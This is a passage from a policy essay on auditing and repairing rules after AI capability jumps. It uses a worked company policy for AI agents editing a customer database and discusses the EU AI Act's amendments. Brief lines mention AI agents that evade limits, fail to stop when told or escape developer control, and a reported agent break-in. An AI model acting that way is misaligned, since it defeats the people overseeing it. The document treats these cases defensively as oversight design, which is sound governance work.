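| Probe case | Has an operator approved the target? | Should this satisfy the rule, given its purpose? | What it suggests |
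|---|---|---|---|
| A gunner looks at a truck, aims and fires | Yes | Yes | The rule works |
| A person accepts forty targets an hour from short summaries | Yes | No | The rule permits what it was meant to prevent |
| A commander studies the footage and orders a strike, and the operator fires without seeing the target | No | Yes | The rule forbids something its purpose allows |
| An AI agent accepts a target that no person has seen | Disputed | No | Someone must decide what "operator" covers |

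A count of disputes would miss the case in the second row. This case is also likely to be common after a capability jump, because software can take over most of a task and leave a person with only the action that the rule names.

Readers can answer the second question only if they know what the rule is for. Judges could not agree on the purpose of the American law on digital recording, and soldiers might not agree on the purpose of the army's rule. If readers disagree on the second question, the people responsible for the rule have to state its purpose before anyone can test whether the words still serve it.

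### Signs in the records

Readers also need facts to answer the question about purpose. A person who accepts a target in five seconds may be careless, or may already have watched the building for an hour. The army's logs could show how long operators look at each target, how many targets they handle in a shift and how often they reject one.

The drafters can make such records more useful by writing down what they assumed. If they expected operators to spend at least a minute on each target, someone can check the logs every month and report when the typical time falls to ten seconds. This could reveal a failing proxy well before readers begin to disagree about the word "approve". But it works only for assumptions the drafters wrote down, and operators who know about the check can leave a target on the screen for a minute while they do something else.

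A very low rejection rate is harder to interpret. Either the software is accurate or the operators have stopped judging its suggestions. In an exercise, the army could add some targets it knows are wrong and count how many the operators reject.

Waivers are another sign. An agency that grants a few exceptions a year is dealing with unusual cases, but if it grants them to most applicants, its rule no longer describes normal practice. A procedure that nobody uses can also be a sign, though an ambiguous one, as with the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. An auditor can examine the systems that came closest to needing the procedure and ask whether including them would have served its purpose.

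## How should a rule set be audited and repaired after a capability jump?

Warning signs such as routine waivers show only that a rule may have stopped working. To find out which words to change and who should change them, an organisation can audit its rules in eight steps.

1. Decide in advance what will trigger an audit.
2. List the terms that carry weight. A term carries weight if reading it in another sense would change what somebody has to do.
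3. Write down what each of those terms presupposes about the system.
4. Test the terms on new cases, including cases that were impossible when the drafters chose the words.
5. Classify each failure as a new object, a failed proxy, a failed presupposition or usage drift.
6. Choose a repair and try the new wording on the same cases.
7. Publish a redline, with a list that says whether each change strengthens or weakens the rule.
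8. Set a date for the next review.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and some steps have better support than others. Tobia's experiments suggest that probe cases can give a reliable baseline, since judges, students and the public sorted vehicles in much the same way. Zhu's count shows that readers who rely on a developer's own account miss many changes, which is why a list of them is needed. Neither study shows that an audit improves safety.

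Listing terms, finding presuppositions and classifying failures depend on reasoning from past cases, such as NHTSA's difficulty with a car that had no driver. It is much harder to notice beforehand that "driver" presupposes a human body than to say so afterwards. One method is to ask who filled each role when the rule took effect, and what that person could not help doing. The army's gunner, for example, could not help looking at the truck he aimed at, so nobody wrote down a requirement to look.

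There are precedents for what should trigger an audit, but no evidence about which kind of trigger works best. The Pentagon requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon changes too much. The EU's AI Act has a similar test, "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's redline of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Both triggers depend on somebody noticing a change in the system or its use, so they could miss a jump that happens gradually as users learn to get more out of the same program. An organisation could also start an audit when software takes over a job that a rule gives to a person, or when an incident occurs that nobody can classify.

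A trigger is a reason to examine a rule, but not necessarily to amend it. Before the European Commission adds a use to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, it looks for "a demonstrable and comparable risk", not just novelty or public concern, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

### A three-line policy

Suppose a company has this policy for the software that cleans up its customer database: "A human operator supervises the system. The system may not act autonomously on production data. Incidents are reported to the operator." Production data means the live records the business uses, not test copies. When the company adopted the policy, the software suggested changes and an employee accepted or rejected each one. Now one AI agent makes the changes, a second agent supervises it, and an engineer reads a summary every Friday.

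Nearly every term in the policy matters, and "operator" also has meanings outside it. In the AI Act, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The company's lawyer might therefore take "the operator" to mean the company, while its engineers take it to mean the supervising agent.

The word "human" in the first line rules out the supervising agent, so the company is breaking its policy unless reading a summary on Fridays counts as supervising. The auditor should report this as a breach, and the company should not "repair" it by redefining "operator" to include software. The meaning of "supervises", a proxy for noticing mistakes in time to stop them, has drifted. It is also unclear whether "the system" now includes the supervising agent. If it does not, the policy does not require anyone to supervise that agent.

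The second line can be read two ways, depending on what counts as the system. The agent that makes the changes does not act autonomously, because it waits for the other agent's approval, but the two agents together act autonomously all night. "Autonomously" was a proxy for "without a person checking first", and it failed when software began to do the checking. The line was also too broad from the start, since it banned even corrections that anyone could undo with a click. It is also unclear whether copying customers' records to another computer counts as acting on them.

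The third line depends on the operator being a person who did not cause the incident. If the engineers have labelled the supervising agent's account "operator", every alert goes to a program that may have approved the mistake, even though a careful reader would take "the operator" to mean the human in the first line. The passive verb also leaves unclear who has to report, and nobody has defined "incidents".

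| Line | Repaired text | Entry in the list of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named employee supervises all the AI agents, including any that supervise others. Each working day the employee checks every change the supervising agent flagged and 50 that it approved, chosen at random. Whenever the agents are running, an employee on duty must be able to stop all of them within five minutes. | Weaker: the employee no longer checks every change. Stronger: someone must be able to stop every agent. |
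| 2 | No AI agent may change, delete or copy production data, directly or through other software, unless an employee has approved it. An employee may approve a type of change in advance if the company could still reverse it completely a week later. Approval by software does not count. | Weaker for reversible changes. Stronger for copying and for indirect changes. |
| 3 | Staff and monitoring software must alert the employee on duty within an hour if an agent changes data without approval, tries to evade a limit or fails to stop when told. No alert may depend on an AI agent to pass it on. | Stronger: it names the events, the deadline and who must report. |

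Whether a change counts as weaker depends on the baseline. The new first line is a great improvement on last week, when nobody checked anything until Friday, but it requires less than the policy did when the company adopted it. Companies will tend to prefer the comparison with recent practice, but the list should use the policy as adopted. Otherwise, a company could break a rule for a year and then describe a weaker one as progress.

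The numbers in the repaired text are also proxies, so the company should record the assumptions behind them. Suppose the agents make 3,000 changes a night and 1% are wrong. A random sample of 50 then has about a 40% chance of including at least one mistake. Over five working days of sampling, that chance rises to about 92%, so the company has to be able to reverse a change a week later. If it could reverse changes for only one day, most mistakes would become permanent before anyone had a good chance of seeing one. The calculation assumes that the employee recognises a mistake on sight, which the company could check by planting mistakes in the sample.

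Trying the new text on old cases also shows that an employee could still approve "all corrections" in advance, as thoughtlessly as the army's operator presses the key. The policy could require each advance approval to name the fields it covers, but no wording can ensure that the employee thinks about what they are approving.

### Choosing a repair

The company mostly replaced its old terms with descriptions of what the agents do. It had other options, each with a different cost.

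| Repair | When it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New definition | The auditor can list the cases that fail | It closes only the gaps somebody has thought of |
| Purpose clause | Readers will meet cases that nobody foresaw | Readers decide what the purpose requires |
| Functional wording | The effect matters more than the machine | People are less sure what the rule allows |
| Delegated power to update | The right answer changes every year or two | Fewer elected people examine each change |
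| Expiry date | The drafters were guessing | Protection may lapse because nobody acts |
| Scheduled review | The term is failing slowly | Staff may treat the review as a formality |

Repairing a rule can create a new problem. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk often depends on whether it is a "safety component", and legislators thought the old definition might cover too much. They added that a component has a safety function if its "intended purpose" is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble explains that features meant only for convenience or performance do not count, and that the provider determines the intended purpose. The definition therefore depends partly on providers' honesty about their intentions. Legislators reduced this problem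 by keeping the other half of the definition, which also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property.

A purpose clause states in the rule itself what the rule is for. The company's might read: "These rules exist so that a person can prevent or undo damage to our records. If a term is unclear, choose the reading that better serves that purpose." The second sentence tells readers how to use the first. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who read statutes strictly by their text have to follow an instruction like this when a statute contains one. It also recommends labelling proxies as proxies, so that officials don't start treating a number as the goal. It found little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, though they have been important in some court decisions. A purpose clause also can't work unless the drafters agree on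 a purpose.

A rule with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless somebody renews it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, favour such clauses because supporters of a rule must then produce evidence that it works. However, an organisation can remove the date, as the Pentagon did with its autonomous weapons directive. Lapsing is also a strange default for a safety rule, since a busy legislature could remove the protection by doing nothing. It may be safer to put expiry dates on permissions instead. The company could let every advance approval lapse after three months, so that if someone forgot to renew one, the agents would stop and the checks would stay in place.

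### Reviews that nobody uses

Scheduled review has the most discouraging evidence of any repair. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, existing review requirements are often ineffective because agencies treat them as box-checking, but reviews often work well outside the US and many experts still recommend them. Dickinson and Frazier warn of "bureaucratic pageantry" unless a statute specifies who reviews the rule, what they measure and which findings lead to a revision.

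The AI Act meets some of these conditions. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, with broader reviews from 2028. The Commission published its first yearly report on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. For the report, it questioned national governments, held a public consultation and examined databases of AI incidents. It also set tests in advance. For example, it could recommend a new prohibition only if it found both a harmful practice that the list missed and a gap in other EU law.

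Most of the governments in the May 2025 discussions saw no need to change the prohibitions. They said the rules had applied for only a few months and enforcement had not begun. One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the risk, but flagged the idea for further monitoring. Two months after the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The suggested ban might not have covered them, since OpenAI could have said it did not intend its models to spread malware.

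A more basic limitation of the yearly review is that it covers the Act's lists but not its definitions, such as the definition of "serious incident" that LawAI has doubts about. The first full review of the Act is not due until August 2029, although the Commission can propose amendments sooner. An auditor who copied the yearly review would check whether the company's policy lacked a fourth line, but might never check whether "operator" still meant a person.

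### Does technology-neutral law last longer?

Drafters can try to avoid the problem by writing technology-neutral rules, which name a result or a kind of conduct instead of a machine. "Do not endanger people in the park" is an example. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, an Aspen Digital handbook. AI can make discrimination, deception and unsafe products more common or harder to see, but it rarely creates new kinds of harm, so a law against the harm may not need to define AI. They warn that technology-specific laws can lock in assumptions about the technology of their day. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so officials had trouble classifying networks that sent data in packets.

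The Sherman Act, the foundation of US antitrust law, is probably the best example of neutral wording that lasted. Since 1890 it has banned contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade" in any industry. But the wording has lasted partly because judges have spent more than a century interpreting it.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows the danger of broad wording. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorised access. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, a literal reading would criminalise sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules before courts interpreted the act's terms more narrowly.

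Neutral wording protects a rule only against the kinds of change its drafters had in mind. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers original works of authorship in any medium "now known or later developed", yet Dickinson and Frazier report that courts have struggled to apply it to AI. The drafters prepared for new media, but the word "authorship" still implies an author.

The AI Act provides evidence both for and against rules that name a specific technology. Its drafters tried to keep it technology-neutral by regulating what people use AI for rather than how engineers build it. This assumed each system would have an intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands. Legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate only applications. The chapter covers models the Act would otherwise have missed, but it also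 introduced the training-compute threshold, which is now among the parts of the Act going out of date fastest.

The debate rests on examples like these, and nobody in it has compared how long neutral and specific laws remain effective. It is also unclear what it means for a law to last, since a neutral text may go a century without amendment while judges and officials keep changing what it covers. A neutrally worded rule still needs updating, but the job moves from the people who wrote it to the people who apply it.

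### Who may update a definition?

In the US, an agency's freedom to update a term depends on what Congress has told it to do. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Cavello and colleagues conclude that Congress can "no longer" leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the statute.

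That probably goes too far. The doctrine concerned words that Congress had left ambiguous, and a statute can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. But an agency that extends an old term to a new technology must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, whereas a reasonable reading used to be enough. The ruling therefore increases the value of express delegation of the kind LawAI recommends for California.

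Even an agency with clear authority has to follow a slow procedure. It normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments, publishes the final rule and then waits 30 days for it to take effect. It can sometimes skip steps for "good cause", or issue a rule that takes effect at once and complete the procedure later. It can also publish guidance, which is quicker but not binding. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that companies can challenge many of these shortcuts in court if an agency uses them too ambitiously.

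In the EU, the answer varies by part of the AI Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight listed areas | The Commission, by delegated act | Every year |
| The eight areas | Parliament and the Council | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council | Every year |
| Compute threshold for models | The Commission, by delegated act | Only the full review, by August 2029 |
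| Definitions such as "serious incident" | Parliament and the Council | Only the full review, by August 2029 |

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each block a delegated act within three months, extendable by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The Digital Omnibus was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It left this division of powers mostly intact, and legislators still control the definitions. The Commission can now waive some duties for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly, but it can no longer formally approve codes of practice or impose a standard template for monitoring plans.

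The Omnibus also showed that legislators can act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted amendments in March and its final position on 16 June. A delegated act can spend up to six months just waiting for objections, so delegation may save less time than its supporters expect, although few amendments will get the priority this one did.

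A new annex lists codes for the types of AI that an outside assessor is qualified to inspect. The last code is a catch-all for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", and the Commission can update the list by delegated act. But another code already covers systems built on general-purpose models, which include most of today's agents, so it is not obvious which code applies to them.

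A company can redefine a term in its own policy without permission, and it can also influence how a legal definition applies to its products. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that rewrites those documents may change which duties apply without changing the product. Inside a company, the engineers who run the agents should not have the final say on what "supervises" means, because a stricter reading would slow their work.

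### What revision does to certainty

People need to know what a rule requires before they can plan around it, and frequent revision makes that harder. For example, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that, the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which left them worse off than those that had gambled on a delay. The next deadline may be less credible as a result.

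Leaving the text alone also creates uncertainty. The company's lawyer and engineers could no longer agree on who the operator was, even though its three-line policy had not changed. When a rule is revised, everyone at least learns on the same day that it has changed.

Lawmakers can reduce the disruption by leaving existing products under the old rules. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the new duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that one unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. This is fair to manufacturers who planned around the old law, but it gives them a reason to rush a single unit to market in November 2027.

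In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes writing the revisions in advance. Lawmakers would pass rules now that take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability or causes a stated amount of harm, with stricter duties at each level. Companies would know what to expect, and politicians would not have to guess how fast AI will improve. One of his examples would ban training a model on data about human psychological weaknesses once it passes a chosen benchmark. But each trigger is itself a proxy. A developer could reach the dangerous capability without passing the benchmark, and the rule would not take effect when people needed it.

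### Reviews that weaken the rule

Reopening a rule to repair it also gives people who want it weakened a chance to push for that. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments in developers' frameworks and found that most of them weakened, removed or relocated the commitments. Legislators face the same pressure, as the Omnibus shows. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. Companies now have to "take measures to support the development" of that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators made the change because of the burden on companies, especially smaller ones, they said, and no new capability had made the old wording obsolete.

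But reviews can also strengthen a rule. Legislators used the same Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. If legislators had refused to reopen the Act, they would have kept the stricter duty on staff training, but also the gap that the bans were meant to close.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if it can show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. This safeguard is useful, but it does not bind Parliament and the Council, who can amend any part of the Act, and "overall" is open to interpretation. A company could adopt a stricter version, in which anyone who proposes a weaker wording must name a new duty that serves the same purpose as the old one.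 It could also repair terms and reduce duties in separate revisions, so that nobody can hide a reduction among the repairs.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are much more likely to do harm by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Early rules tend to get the details wrong, and then businesses adapt to them and resist change. A rule can also spread far beyond the place that adopted it. California's flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would rely first on the common law, which judges develop case by case. In negligence cases, courts already decide whether someone took reasonable care, and they can do so in a case about an AI system without defining "AI system". Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no drafter could have predicted.

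One recommendation for legislators who must act sooner is to use "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until regulators can enforce it. The Commission had proposed something similar for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would have started six months after it confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, and no later than a final deadline. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but apply even if the standards aren't ready.

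The argument for waiting is strongest when harm is visible, limited and possible to compensate. A lawsuit needs an injured person who knows who caused the injury. If a model escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody, there may be no one who can sue, and damages can't remedy a pandemic. Dickinson and Frazier accept that truly new, systemic risks may justify narrow, temporary laws.

Their argument is also mainly about passing new laws. When a rule is already in force, what it covers can change even if nobody amends it, as the cloning case showed. An audit that ends with "no amendment needed" takes little effort and gives the next auditor a baseline.

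Waiting to amend a rule helps only if it produces experience with the rule. EU governments said in 2025 that it was too early to amend the list of high-risk uses, because the duties attached to it did not yet apply. Legislators then postponed those duties by at least 16 months, which also delays the experience of applying them.

Before rewriting a rule, an organisation can leave it in force and restrict the AI system while it gathers evidence. The company with the three-line policy could let its agents work on a copy of the database for three months while an employee approves every change to the real one. It would then have logs of the agents' mistakes before deciding how much checking to give up.
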